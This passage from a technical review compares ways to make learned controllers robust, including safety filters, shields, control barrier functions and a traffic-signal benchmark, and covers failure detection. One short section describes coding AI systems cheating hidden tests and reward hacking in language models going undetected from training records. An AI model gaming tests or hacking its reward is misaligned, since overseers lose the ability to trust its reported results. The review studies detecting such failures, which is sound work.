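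Reinforcement learning does not avoid the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler searched for a controller for a version of Doyle's system using only the reward and no model. The resulting controller's objective value was 8.3% worse than the optimum, and it was stable only for m between 0.963 and 1.011. The fragility came from the objective, which measures performance on one exact system. A shortage of data was not the cause, because the researchers calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs.

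Lee and colleagues show that such systems are also hard to learn. In their version, if the penalty on effort and the sensor noise are both 100 times smaller, a learner needs about 1,000 times as much data to get equally close to the optimum. This limit applies to every learning method, including those that give the controller a history of past observations.

### Replies to Doyle

Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee of good margins, but many individual designs have them. Doyle advised checking each design's margins. Lee and colleagues call their version of the example contrived, but they expect similar sensitivity in real systems that respond much more strongly to some actions than to others.

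A controller can also be fragile without estimation. The regulator's wide margin holds for controllers that act continuously, but Lee and colleagues point out that digital controllers, which act at fixed intervals, have no such general guarantee even when the state is known exactly.

They also defend estimation by showing that, with enough data, fitting a model and then acting as if it were exact comes within a factor of two of the lowest excess cost their theory allows for any learning method. A system that is hard to control this way is hard for other methods too, provided the true system is among the models considered.

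Designers can also accept a slightly worse estimate in exchange for a wider margin. One way is to design the filter for more disturbance than the system really has. This works only if the extra disturbance enters in the right place. In Doyle's example, the disturbance affects both states at once, and increasing it makes the margin smaller.

Venkataraman and Seiler found a more direct remedy, which was to multiply the controller's actions during training by a random factor that varied by up to 40% either way. Larger variations gave wider margins but worse performance on the original system. This is in effect domain randomisation applied to actuator strength.

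## Fourth view: put a safety filter around the controller

Repairing the reward, training for the worst case and estimating the real conditions can all make the learned controller more reliable. Engineers who use safety filters treat the controller as unreliable however well it has been trained, so they have a simpler component check each of its actions.

The main argument for this approach is that neural networks are very hard to verify. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights alone cannot establish a rate that low. A filter is easier to verify because its only goal is to keep the system safe. Verifying the filter does not take more work when the controller is more complex,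 and engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

The same design can protect against human failure. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A filter called Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force had added less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

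### Shields and backup controllers

A shield blocks forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield placed before the controller gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while a shield placed after the controller replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

The designers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "an open valve must stay open for at least three seconds". An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move available to it and the system responds. It finds every state from which the system can obey the rules forever, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states. The model of the environment can be coarse, provided it includes everything the real environment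 might do.

The shield has to plan ahead because a system can reach a state that breaks no rule but from which it can no longer avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

Runtime assurance usually works by switching to a backup controller, such as one that brakes as hard as possible. At each step, the filter does the following:

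1. Predict the next state if the learned controller's action goes ahead.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state until the system reaches a condition it can safely remain in, such as a standstill.
3. If the whole simulated path is safe, allow the action. Otherwise, switch to the backup controller now.

The backup controller still works at the moment of the switch because the previous step's check confirmed it.

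*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that a filter can act too late if it uses the popular shortcut of simulating the learned controller instead and switching when the simulation shows a collision. Suppose the learned controller has failed and never brakes, and the filter simulates one second ahead. At 15 m/s, the simulation shows a collision only when the obstacle is 15 m away, which is too late to stop, and the car hits it at 6.7 m/s. Simulating two seconds ahead would be enough at this speed but not at 30 m/s, where the car needs 75 m to stop and the simulation covers only 60 m.

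The filter should switch to the backup controller before the system leaves its recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe. Miller and colleagues point out that this can be too cautious. If a car's backup controller can only brake, the filter keeps the car at least its stopping distance from any obstacle, even when the learned controller could safely steer round it.

Miller and colleagues' own solution is to train the switch by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for leaving the learned controller in charge and penalising it for reaching an unsafe state. They proved that a large enough finite penalty makes the best switch safe, if a safe one exists. With their settings, and 1 point for each of up to 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500 points, while even an endless safe run earns at most 200. In their simulated tests, the trained switch caused no violations and often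 left the learned controller in charge over 50% more than the look-ahead methods did. But the proof covers only the best possible switch, which ordinary training may not find. A learned switch also loses much of the filter's original advantage, which was that engineers could verify it.

Switching between the learned controller and the backup can be jerky. When the backup brakes hard, the car is soon safe again, so the learned controller takes over and speeds up, and the backup brakes again. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until a release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

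### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method before extending it. The standard method has three parts.

**The safe set.** The designers choose a function h that is zero or more on safe states and negative elsewhere. For the braking car, a natural choice is the spare stopping distance,

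h = d − v²/2a

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking that the filter counts on.

**The rate condition.** The filter limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the designers choose. When h is large it may fall quickly, but when h reaches zero it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. If the car brakes at u, then h changes at a rate of v(u/a − 1). Without braking, the car loses v metres of spare distance every second. With full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink together, so h stays the same. Putting this rate into the condition gives

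u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

When the learned controller outputs an action u₀, the filter finds the action u that minimises (u − u₀)² while meeting the safety condition. With several actions, such as braking and steering, it finds the closest permitted combination. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly.

Suppose a is 5 m/s², v is 15 m/s and α is 1 per second. With 15 m to spare, the car does not have to brake. With 7.5 m to spare, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, so the filter raises a learned controller's output of zero braking to 2.5 m/s² but leaves an output of 4 m/s² unchanged. With nothing to spare, the car must brake at the full 5 m/s². A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α at 10 per second, it does nothing until the spare distance falls to 1.5 m.

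### The braking car with a filter

Take a filter that acts at the last safe moment, and let it allow for a wet road and a reading up to 1 m too long. The car needs 22.5 m to stop at 5 m/s², so the filter brakes when the reading falls to

22.5 + 1 = 23.5 m

If the road is wet and the reading is 1 m too long, the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. On a dry road with a correct reading, it needs only 18.75 m and stops 4.75 m short of the obstacle, because the filter must always brake early enough for the worst case. The calculation assumes that the filter checks continuously. If it checks ten times a second, it has to look one step ahead and brake at the first reading below 25 m.

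A controller trained for the same worst case would lose the same 4.75 m, but the filter is easier to check. Engineers can verify the filter's arithmetic by hand, whereas they would have to establish that a trained network brakes early enough in every situation.

In this example the filter always brakes before the controller does, so the controller's learned braking point of 19 m no longer matters. A filter designed for a dry road and perfect readings would wait until 18.75 m, so it would never overrule the controller and would not protect against a wet road or a false reading. The protection comes entirely from the allowances that engineers build into the filter.

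### When the filter sees only an estimate

The rate condition has to hold for the true state, but the filter calculates it from a state estimate. Dean and colleagues give a sufficient requirement: a single action must satisfy the condition for every state that could have produced the current reading. This is difficult to check or enforce in general, so they use the estimate and subtract a safety margin:

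rate of change of h + αh − (A + B × |u|) ≥ 0

A and B both grow with the largest possible estimation error. B multiplies the size of the action because a stronger action makes its effect more uncertain. If a control barrier function satisfies this tighter condition, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys it keeps the true state safe. For the braking car with a known speed, B is zero and the margin is the same as subtracting 1 m from the reading.

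In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) compare filters that tighten the safety condition at the estimated state with filters that require safety for every possible state. For the braking car, both lead to the same action, because the shortest possible distance is always the worst case.

They differ when a robot can go round an obstacle. Suppose the robot estimates that it is 10 cm left of the obstacle's centre, with a possible error of 30 cm. Steering left is sensible if the estimate is right, but if the robot is really 20 cm to the right, steering left takes it across the front of the obstacle. A filter that requires safety for every possible state may reject both directions, so the robot slows down or stops. A filter that tightens the condition at the estimate steers the robot to one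 side, but the robot can hit the obstacle if the margin is too small. With a large error, Dean and colleagues' version may have no valid solution.

### Two filters that combine the approaches

Rober and colleagues split the rate condition into a part that does not depend on the action, called the drift, and a part that does. Their first filter, DMR-CBF, uses the worst drift over all possible states but calculates the action's effect only at the estimated state. The filter therefore allows for the robot being closer to the obstacle than it seems, but the robot still commits to one direction around it.

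The remaining risk is that the action works less well in the true state than in the estimated one. After choosing an action, the filter can calculate the largest possible shortfall. If the action satisfies the filter's condition with at least that much margin, it satisfies the original condition in every possible state. This check is the certificate, and the system is provably safe for as long as every action passes it.

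The certificate always holds for the braking car if its speed is known, because the effect of braking on h does not depend on the distance, so there is no shortfall. Steering round an obstacle is harder to certify. A filter that changes the action as little as possible normally chooses one that only just meets its condition, so any possible shortfall makes the check fail. The guarantee therefore tends to lapse just when the filter intervenes, although the action may still be safe. Rober and colleagues do not report how often the certificate held in their tests.

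The second filter, NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case search with a neural network that predicts how much to tighten the condition. The network first learns to copy DMR-CBF's corrections. It then trains in simulation, with penalties for unsafe true states, large changes to the controller's actions and unnecessary tightening. The resulting filter is faster and less cautious than DMR-CBF, but it has no safety guarantee, because the network may tighten the condition too little in states it has not trained on.

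The team tested the filters on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, which had to fly round an obstacle while staying within tilt and height limits. They ran each filter 1,000 times at each error level. The table gives results for the larger of the two error levels they report in detail.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Ran out of time | Time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
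| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The two new filters added less than 0.1 s to the flight compared with the standard filter. The filter that required safety for every possible state was also safe, but it needed 20 times as much computation as DMR-CBF and sometimes failed to reach the goal in time. No unsafe runs in 1,000 is consistent with a true unsafe rate of up to about 0.3%, so the result is strong but well short of aviation standards. The comparison also left out Dean and colleagues' filter.

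In a simpler task on flat ground, both new filters avoided every collision, even when the position error could reach 50 cm, twice the radius of the obstacle. The error in each run was constant and within the limit given to the filter, so the test covered bias but not errors above that limit.

Rober and colleagues then tested NMR-CBF on a four-legged Unitree Go2, which had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. It stayed safe in seven of ten trials with a standard filter and in all ten with NMR-CBF. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would occur with the standard filter by chance about one time in ten, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the simulations. The team had also measured the drift beforehand and set the filter's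 error bound to cover it. They did not test the filter that can issue a certificate on the robot.

### Keeping a safe action available

A barrier condition can require an action that the machine cannot perform. If a filter assumes 6 m/s² of braking but the wet road allows only 5 m/s², it may call for braking that the vehicle cannot achieve. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition at a heavy penalty when no action satisfies it. The optimisation then always has a solution, though the resulting action may be unsafe.

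van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, found a way to guarantee a safe action despite limits on the actuators and errors in the estimate. Their filter works as follows:

1. Start from the current estimate and simulate a backup controller for a few seconds.
2. Surround the predicted path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true path.
3. Choose actions that keep the whole envelope safe and make it end inside a small backup set, where the backup controller can hold the system indefinitely.

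While these conditions hold, at least one safe action is always available, because the system can follow the backup controller. The envelope has to widen with time because small errors can grow, and in the general formula it widens exponentially. At a growth rate of 1 per second, an error of 10 cm becomes 74 cm after two seconds, so a long simulation can make the filter very cautious. Van Wijk and colleagues also derive a second formula that can give a narrower envelope when the backup controller makes nearby paths converge.

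In a simulated test of the method, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation below 0.1 radians per second, with an initial estimation error of up to 0.02. The spacecraft exceeded the limit with a standard backup filter but not with the new one. The proof requires a known bound on the estimation error and a backup controller that tolerates such errors. It also assumes an exact model of the system, so it covers sensor faults but not a mismatch with the simulator.

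### Objections and replies

Critics can object that safety filters need the same knowledge as the other remedies. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. The filter that brakes at 23.5 m, for example, makes no allowance for delay. If the brakes respond 0.1 s late on a wet road and the distance reading is 1 m too long, the car hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s.

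One reply is that a filter needs only a much simpler model than a training simulator. The braking filter needs to know only the weakest braking, the largest reading error and the longest delay. Another is to learn the barrier function from data. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) trains one on recorded runs without a model of the system. The learned function scores each state as the lower of the state's own safety margin and the best score among the next states. But the filter still uses a model while running to work out how each action would change the score. The guarantee covers only one step ahead and assumes that the network has learned the function without error.

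The error bound is harder to justify. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 2 m on a wet road, the 23.5 m filter lets the car hit the obstacle at 3.2 m/s. Engineers can choose a wider bound, but the car then stops further from every obstacle. They can also measure the errors first, as Rober and colleagues did, but if the sensor later develops a new fault, its errors may exceed the measured range.

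Sometimes no safe action exists. If a pedestrian steps out 10 m in front of a car at 15 m/s, a filter can reduce the impact speed but cannot prevent the collision. Van Wijk and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because it applies only to systems that start in a recoverable state. Tomashevskiy similarly assumes, for a shield in simulated traffic, that every state the car encounters has a fallback action that meets the limit. To prevent the collision, the filter would have to slow the car before the pedestrian appeared. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² stops within 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s, but the filter enforces that speed only if whoever defined the safe set accounted for hidden pedestrians.

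The safe set is therefore a specification, and it can be as incomplete as a reward or a cost function. Defenders can reply that it is usually shorter than a reward and so easier to inspect.

Auto GCAS shows how much such a specification may need to include. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not take over during landing or refuelling, for example, and the pilot must be able to turn it off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false recovery.

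The designers therefore studied when pilots themselves would pull up, and decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. On a dry road, the 23.5 m filter brakes about 0.3 s before the last safe moment, well within that limit. However, people in a car may be less tolerant of sudden braking than fighter pilots.

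## Which defences work under conditions they were not built for?

Experiments support each of the four views, but most of them tested a remedy on the fault it was designed for. Rober and colleagues, for example, measured their robot's drift before setting the filter's error bound. The views differ on what happens when a fault is larger than the designers expected, or of another kind.

### Eighteen remedies on ten road networks

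The broadest direct comparison is Sim2Signal, in which Al Rafi and colleagues trained traffic-signal controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and installed them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They used ten road networks from five cities in the United States, Germany and China, with between one and 16 signals. Before adding any fault, they adjusted the simulated vehicles until a controller's average travel time differed by less than 20 s between the two simulators. They then introduced one fault at a time, in 33 settings:

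- **Observation.** Detectors give noisy readings, fail and report zero, or see only the last 10 to 100 m of road.
- **Action.** Signal changes take effect 20 to 60 s late, or the timing rules of American signals block many of the changes a controller requests.
- **Transition.** Vehicles drive as if they were loaded, or as if it were raining or snowing.
- **Reward.** The true objective has different weights from the training reward, and in some settings includes emissions or near-collisions, which the training simulator cannot calculate.

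The team tried 18 remedies on two base controllers, DQN (a neural-network form of Q-learning) and PressLight (a design specific to traffic signals). Each remedy could use up to 300 simulated hours of traffic, at most 100 of them in the second simulator. For every fault except the flawed reward, the main score is the rise in average travel time compared with the training simulator.

The table gives this rise in seconds for DQN, first without a remedy and then with one. It shows each remedy on two networks, the one where the remedy helped most and the one where it did worst, compared with no remedy.

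| Fault | Remedy | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes take effect 20 s late | Predict the state in which the action will take effect | Bullhead City, 1 signal: 2,053 → 21 | Hangzhou, 1 signal: 243 → 213 |
| Signal-timing rules | Domain randomisation with a shield | Bullhead City, 1 signal: 1,759 → 33 | Tempe, 1 signal: 16 → 17 |
| Detectors see only 20 m | Reconstruct the true reading | Bullhead City, 1 signal: 2,212 → 13 | Hangzhou, 1 signal: 135 → 264 |
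| Each detector has a 50% chance of failing | Reconstruct the true reading | Ingolstadt, 7 signals: 686 → 177 | Ingolstadt, 1 signal: 8 → 186 |
| Heavily loaded vehicles | Grounded action transformation | Cologne, 1 signal: 728 → 86 | Cologne, 3 signals: 183 → 340 |

The largest rises mean gridlock. With a 20 s delay and no remedy, only 112 vehicles got through the Bullhead City junction in an hour, compared with 1,370 when the controller predicted the delayed state. Congested networks generally lost the most performance and regained the most with remedies. The single Ingolstadt junction, the least congested of the ten networks, had little performance to regain, and several remedies made it worse.

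### Delay and signal rules

Delay did more damage than any other fault. In the 40 delay tests with DQN, the median rise in travel time was 466 s with no remedy. Delayed-Q, the prediction method in the table, cut the median rise to 60 s, and it did better than no remedy in all 80 tests across the two base controllers. Training under the delay helped much less than predicting its effect, since a version that trained under the same delay but acted on the current reading still had a median rise of 350 s.

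The delay tests also come closest to testing unexpected conditions, because every remedy assumed a delay of 20 s. When that was correct, Delayed-Q reduced DQN's median loss from 404 s to 22 s. When the true delay was 60 s, it reduced the loss from 529 s to 85 s. This is good evidence for estimation, but the conditions were only mildly unexpected, because the designers knew there was a delay and were wrong only about its length. The exception is the single Hangzhou junction, where Delayed-Q recovered little and, with PressLight, training under the delay without any prediction did better.

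Under the signal-timing rules, a different combination, domain randomisation with a shield, recovered the most travel time, slightly ahead of grounded action transformation with a shield. The shield offers the controller only legal changes. Without it, a forbidden request has no effect and the signal keeps its current phase. Some controllers made over 250 such requests an hour at a single junction, and the shield reduced that number to zero. However, legal actions can still be bad. In one test with PressLight on the three-signal Bullhead City network, adding a shield to grounded action transformation raised the loss from 32 s to 448 s, although the results varied widely between evaluation runs.

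### Sensor faults

Reconstruction, which estimates what a faulty sensor should have read, had the lowest median loss of any remedy for sensor faults. It did better than four methods that train the controller on a compressed description of the readings, where the description is meant to stay the same when sensors are faulty. However, reconstruction's results varied greatly between networks, as the table shows.

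Detector failure was the hardest case. In 17 of the 40 failure tests with DQN, every remedy did worse than using no remedy. At the single Tempe junction, with a 50% chance of failure for each detector, travel time rose by 12 s with no remedy, 90 s with the best remedy and 342 s with domain randomisation. Such failures are common on real roads. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which a quarter sent no data.

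Luck probably explains part of this result, because each score without a remedy comes from a single run in which detectors fail at random. At the single Cologne junction, the loss was 61 s when each detector had a 5% chance of failing but only 51 s when the chance was 70%. This suggests that which detectors failed mattered more than how many.

Domain randomisation can be tested directly inside and outside the range of conditions used in training. Controllers were trained with noise levels of up to 5 and tested at levels of 3, 5, 10 and 20. With DQN, domain randomisation did better than no remedy in eight of the 20 tests inside the training range and 17 of the 20 outside it. The difference arose mainly because mild noise often did so little harm that there was almost nothing to gain, so it is weak evidence that the method handles unfamiliar conditions well. For failed detectors, training covered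 failure rates of 10% to 30%. At 50% and 70%, domain randomisation did better than no remedy in only eight of 20 tests.

A fixed timetable that changes the lights every 30 seconds reads no sensors, so sensor faults can't affect it. At a 70% detector failure rate, it gave shorter travel times than DQN on nine of the ten networks, whichever remedy DQN used. With no fault, DQN was faster on all ten. This supports the case for a backup controller that doesn't depend on the part that has failed. However, Al Rafi and colleagues used the timetable only for comparison and did not test a system that switches to it.

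### Changed traffic and hidden objectives

Estimating vehicle properties had no clear advantage over domain randomisation when the vehicles behaved differently. The estimation method used 100 runs in the second simulator to estimate five properties, such as the vehicles' braking and the gaps they leave. Domain randomisation varied the same five properties and used no runs from that simulator. Randomisation gave the shorter travel time in 43 of 80 tests and estimation in 37. Even in snow, the most extreme setting, estimation gave the shorter time in only 12 of 20 tests. But the randomised ranges already included the snow values of all five properties, so these tests provide little evidence about conditions outside those ranges.

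Of the three reward remedies, only Reward Inference did better overall than using no remedy. It estimates the hidden weights from trial runs and retrains the controller in simulation. With DQN, it raised the true score in 24 of 40 tests and left it unchanged in the other 16. It could not lower the score because it was allowed to keep the original controller when no new one scored higher, an option the other two remedies lacked.

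That rule accounts for much of Reward Inference's advantage. Dynamic reward shaping, which searches for good weights by trial and error, did worse than no remedy in 18 of the 40 tests. If it too could have kept the original controller, it would have beaten Reward Inference in 12 tests and lost in 16. Both methods also choose between controllers by their true scores in the second simulator, which the designers of a real system might be unable to calculate.

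Al Rafi and colleagues wrote a flawed objective while building the benchmark. Their first fairness score penalised a junction for letting more vehicles through from one road than from another. In gridlock hardly anything moves from any road, so a gridlocked junction scored better than one that shared its time fairly. They fixed the score by adding a penalty for waiting.

### How far the traffic results go

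The "real" system in these tests is a second simulator, and travel time measures performance more than safety. SUMO's traffic is collision-free by design because the simulator turns would-be crashes into emergency stops. Only one of the four hidden objectives includes near-collisions, and it counts only rear-end conflicts. A remedy that prevents gridlock in these tests may therefore not prevent accidents.

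The scores also overstate how well the remedies work. For the observation, action and transition faults, each score is the average of the best five of up to 100 evaluation runs, and the team trained every controller with a single random seed. The many cases in which no remedy helped are therefore more convincing, but small differences between remedies are weaker evidence. The two base controllers provide some reassurance, since their losses under the best remedy were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases.

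The most important limit is that each remedy was tested only on the type of fault it was designed for. Nobody tested Delayed-Q with a failed detector, or reconstruction with a delayed signal. In Sim2Signal, estimation works best when the designers know what has changed and the controller can predict its effect. The benchmark does not show what to do when nobody knows which part of the control loop is at fault.

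### Controllers on real machines

Real machines produce faults that nobody chose, but they are of little use for deciding among the four views. Engineers combine several defences and place limits around the controller, so a good safety record is not evidence for any single defence.

Drone racing has produced some of the most impressive results. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes autonomous drones that have beaten human world champions, including one that won an externally organised competition using a single cheap camera. These drones used pipelines of separate modules rather than a single network that turns images into commands. Swift, which beat human champions in June 2022, combined training in simulation with data from real flights, so its success is partly due to estimation.

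Drones that fly directly from images have had tighter limits. In several earlier projects, software capped the thrust at 2.7 times the drone's weight, and the images were computer-generated rather than taken by the drone's camera. *Dream to Fly* (2025) also used computer-generated images to fly a real drone round a figure-of-eight track. The flight closely matched the simulation, which is good evidence that the simulator's physics was accurate, but the trial did not test whether the controller could handle a real camera's errors.

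Domain randomisation has worked with real cameras. In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), a vision system trained only on varied and unrealistic simulated scenes guided a real drone about as well as one trained on real data. *SkyDreamer* reports much harder flying with real images, at up to 6 g, and rates its own drone as "likely" to be at champion level.

In 2022 a team trained a controller in simulation to run a real tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds very hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. They then ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. According to *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks* (2022), the controller had to choose each action within 50 microseconds, so the team had to keep its network small. They used a larger network to guide the training, since that one did not have to run on the machine. The team learned part of what they needed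 to know only through repeated rounds of training and deployment, which is a reason to collect real data.

The TCV controller's main weakness was poor accuracy, which reduced its performance. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports that such controllers still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback control, including errors that persisted after the plasma had settled. An improved version controlled the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurately in simulation, and new runs on TCV supported the simulated results.

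On another tokamak, DIII-D in the United States, engineers varied the starting temperatures of the simulated plasma and changed the initial coil currents by up to 100 amperes either way. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) treats the controller as robust within these ranges. Outside them, it can still work, but less precisely. This failure is milder than the one in the braking example, probably because plasma control uses constant feedback, which gives the controller many chances to correct an error.

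Cars on public roads have the most protection around them. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruise controller trained to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The team replayed recorded journeys from the I-24 highway in Tennessee instead of tuning a full traffic simulator, which avoided some of the errors a simulator would add. When 4% of vehicles used the controller, fuel use fell by more than 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves. The controller still worked when the team added lane changes or removed information about traffic further ahead.

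All those results come from simulation. In November 2022 a research consortium tested traffic-smoothing controllers, including some trained by reinforcement learning, in 100 cars on I-24 itself. We can't infer from the simulated fuel savings how such cars would handle a sensor fault or an emergency stop, and we would not learn much more from a trial in which neither occurred.

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a rare on-road comparison of driving with and without a safety filter. Its planner learned a reward from human driving and drove on the Las Vegas Strip. A trained operator had to take over at construction zones and bus stops and for emergency vehicles, so the planner never had to handle an unfamiliar ambulance, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues use as an example of a blind spot.

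Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. This looks like a success for the filter, but if it had made no difference, both interventions would still have fallen in the unfiltered miles about 31% of the time:

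(8.8 / 15.7)² ≈ 0.31

The newer robot trials have a similar problem. The races between drones, the protective shutdown that saved Fey and colleagues' overheating humanoid and the operator in Las Vegas all limited the damage from failures. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that a clean record is only partly due to the controller.

### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would use one machine and give a team from each view the same starting controller, simulator, real data and computing time. The machine could be a small car that has to stop for obstacles, or a four-legged robot. It would then go as follows:

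1. Before any test, each team states which faults its remedy covers and how large they can be.
2. An independent group adds faults inside those limits, then faults twice as large.
3. The same group adds a fault of a kind that no team named, as Dao and Fern did when they tied a spring to a robot's leg.
4. The group counts breaches of physical limits, and separately measures how much performance each remedy costs when nothing is wrong. Some of the limits stay hidden from the teams.

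The views predict different results. If estimation deserves its lead in Sim2Signal, its failures should increase slowly as a known fault grows, but it has no obvious advantage against an unknown kind of fault. Robust training should prevent breaches inside its stated set but reduce ordinary performance the most. A filter should prevent breaches even when the controller is poor, as long as the filter's error bound holds. Researchers who start with the objective would expect all the other teams to break the hidden limits, because nobody wrote those limits down.

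The number of trials matters as much as the design. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 35 trials of each remedy to distinguish a breach rate of 5% from one of 30%, and about 435 to distinguish 5% from 10%. SPiDR reports five or ten robot trials per controller, and the study of a filter on a walking robot used ten.

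## Can a failure be detected before it does harm?

Engineers can look for faults both before deployment and during operation. Before deployment, they can test a controller at length, and failures in simulation hurt nobody. A flawed reward has already shaped the controller by then, so this is the time to look for its effects. Brakes may wear and sensors may fail only after deployment, and only a monitor that runs during operation can detect those faults.

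| Method | Flawed reward | Sensor fault | Mismatch with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** check a measure kept out of the reward | Yes, if the measure covers the harm | Only if the tests include the fault | Only if the tests use the real system |
| **Before:** search for failures in simulation | Yes, if the definition of failure covers the harm | Only if the simulator includes the fault | Only if the search can vary whatever is wrong |
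| **Before:** compare actions with a trusted controller's | Sometimes | No | No |
| **During:** compare readings with predictions | No | Yes, though a constant bias needs a second sensor | Yes, once it affects the motion |
| **During:** look for unfamiliar inputs | Rarely | If the readings look unusual | If it leads to unusual readings |
| **During:** compare several models | Not if they share the reward | Sometimes | Not if they share the error |

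### Measures kept out of the reward

The simplest test is to measure something that training did not reward. The 19 m controller's collision log looks normal, but a log of its stopping distances shows a gap of 25 cm on every run. Bora's humanoid had better training results with its waist jammed against the end stop, and a plot of its joint angles would have shown the fault immediately.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write code, hides some of the tests that a program must pass. A cheating solution should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Some cheating solutions failed the visible tests too, so a team that examined only high-scoring solutions would have missed them.

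The training record cannot replace an outside measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for language models by comparing two cases that produce the same record, one with reward hacking and one without. A monitor that has only the record must give the same answer in both, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. Likewise, at the blocked junction, the log of a car that drives straight on is the same whether its designers think a crash is as bad as 100 points of delay or 100,000.

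Someone still has to choose the measure, but a human auditor might object to a 25 cm gap without having thought of it beforehand. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes that auditors watch a robot's runs in short pieces and mark each piece as acceptable or not. The robot would then come with a sheet giving the acceptable share for each task. But Bharadhwaj concedes that people can't supervise training for hours or days. Auditors will also miss rare failures. Someone who watches 100 runs has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, but only a 1% chance if it occurs once in 10,000.

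### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for rare failures deliberately. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a second learning algorithm to control the disturbances in a simulator, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other vehicles. The tested system stays fixed. At each step the search algorithm picks a disturbance x and receives a reward of

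- log p(x), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, while the run continues
- a large bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is how far the system was from failing.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure has the highest total. Without the first term, the search could return absurd cases, such as an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment.

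Suppose the disturbance to the 19 m controller is a single reading error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An error of 1 m causes a crash, but so does an error just over 0.25 m, which is about 6.5 times as likely. The search should therefore return the smaller error, which shows how small the margin is.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. This is not an accident rate, because they started from positions likely to lead to a conflict and deliberately searched for collisions. In several cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first advice. In others, a pilot initially did the opposite of what the system advised, which is very unlikely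 in practice.

For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no collision was possible or the search had missed one. The search varied only the pilots' manoeuvres, and the simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not have found a collision caused by a bad reading.

A system that sometimes fails can still be safer than its predecessor. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with the older TCAS. A differential version of the search therefore runs both systems side by side and rewards cases in which only the new one fails. Engineers could use it to check a controller after retraining.

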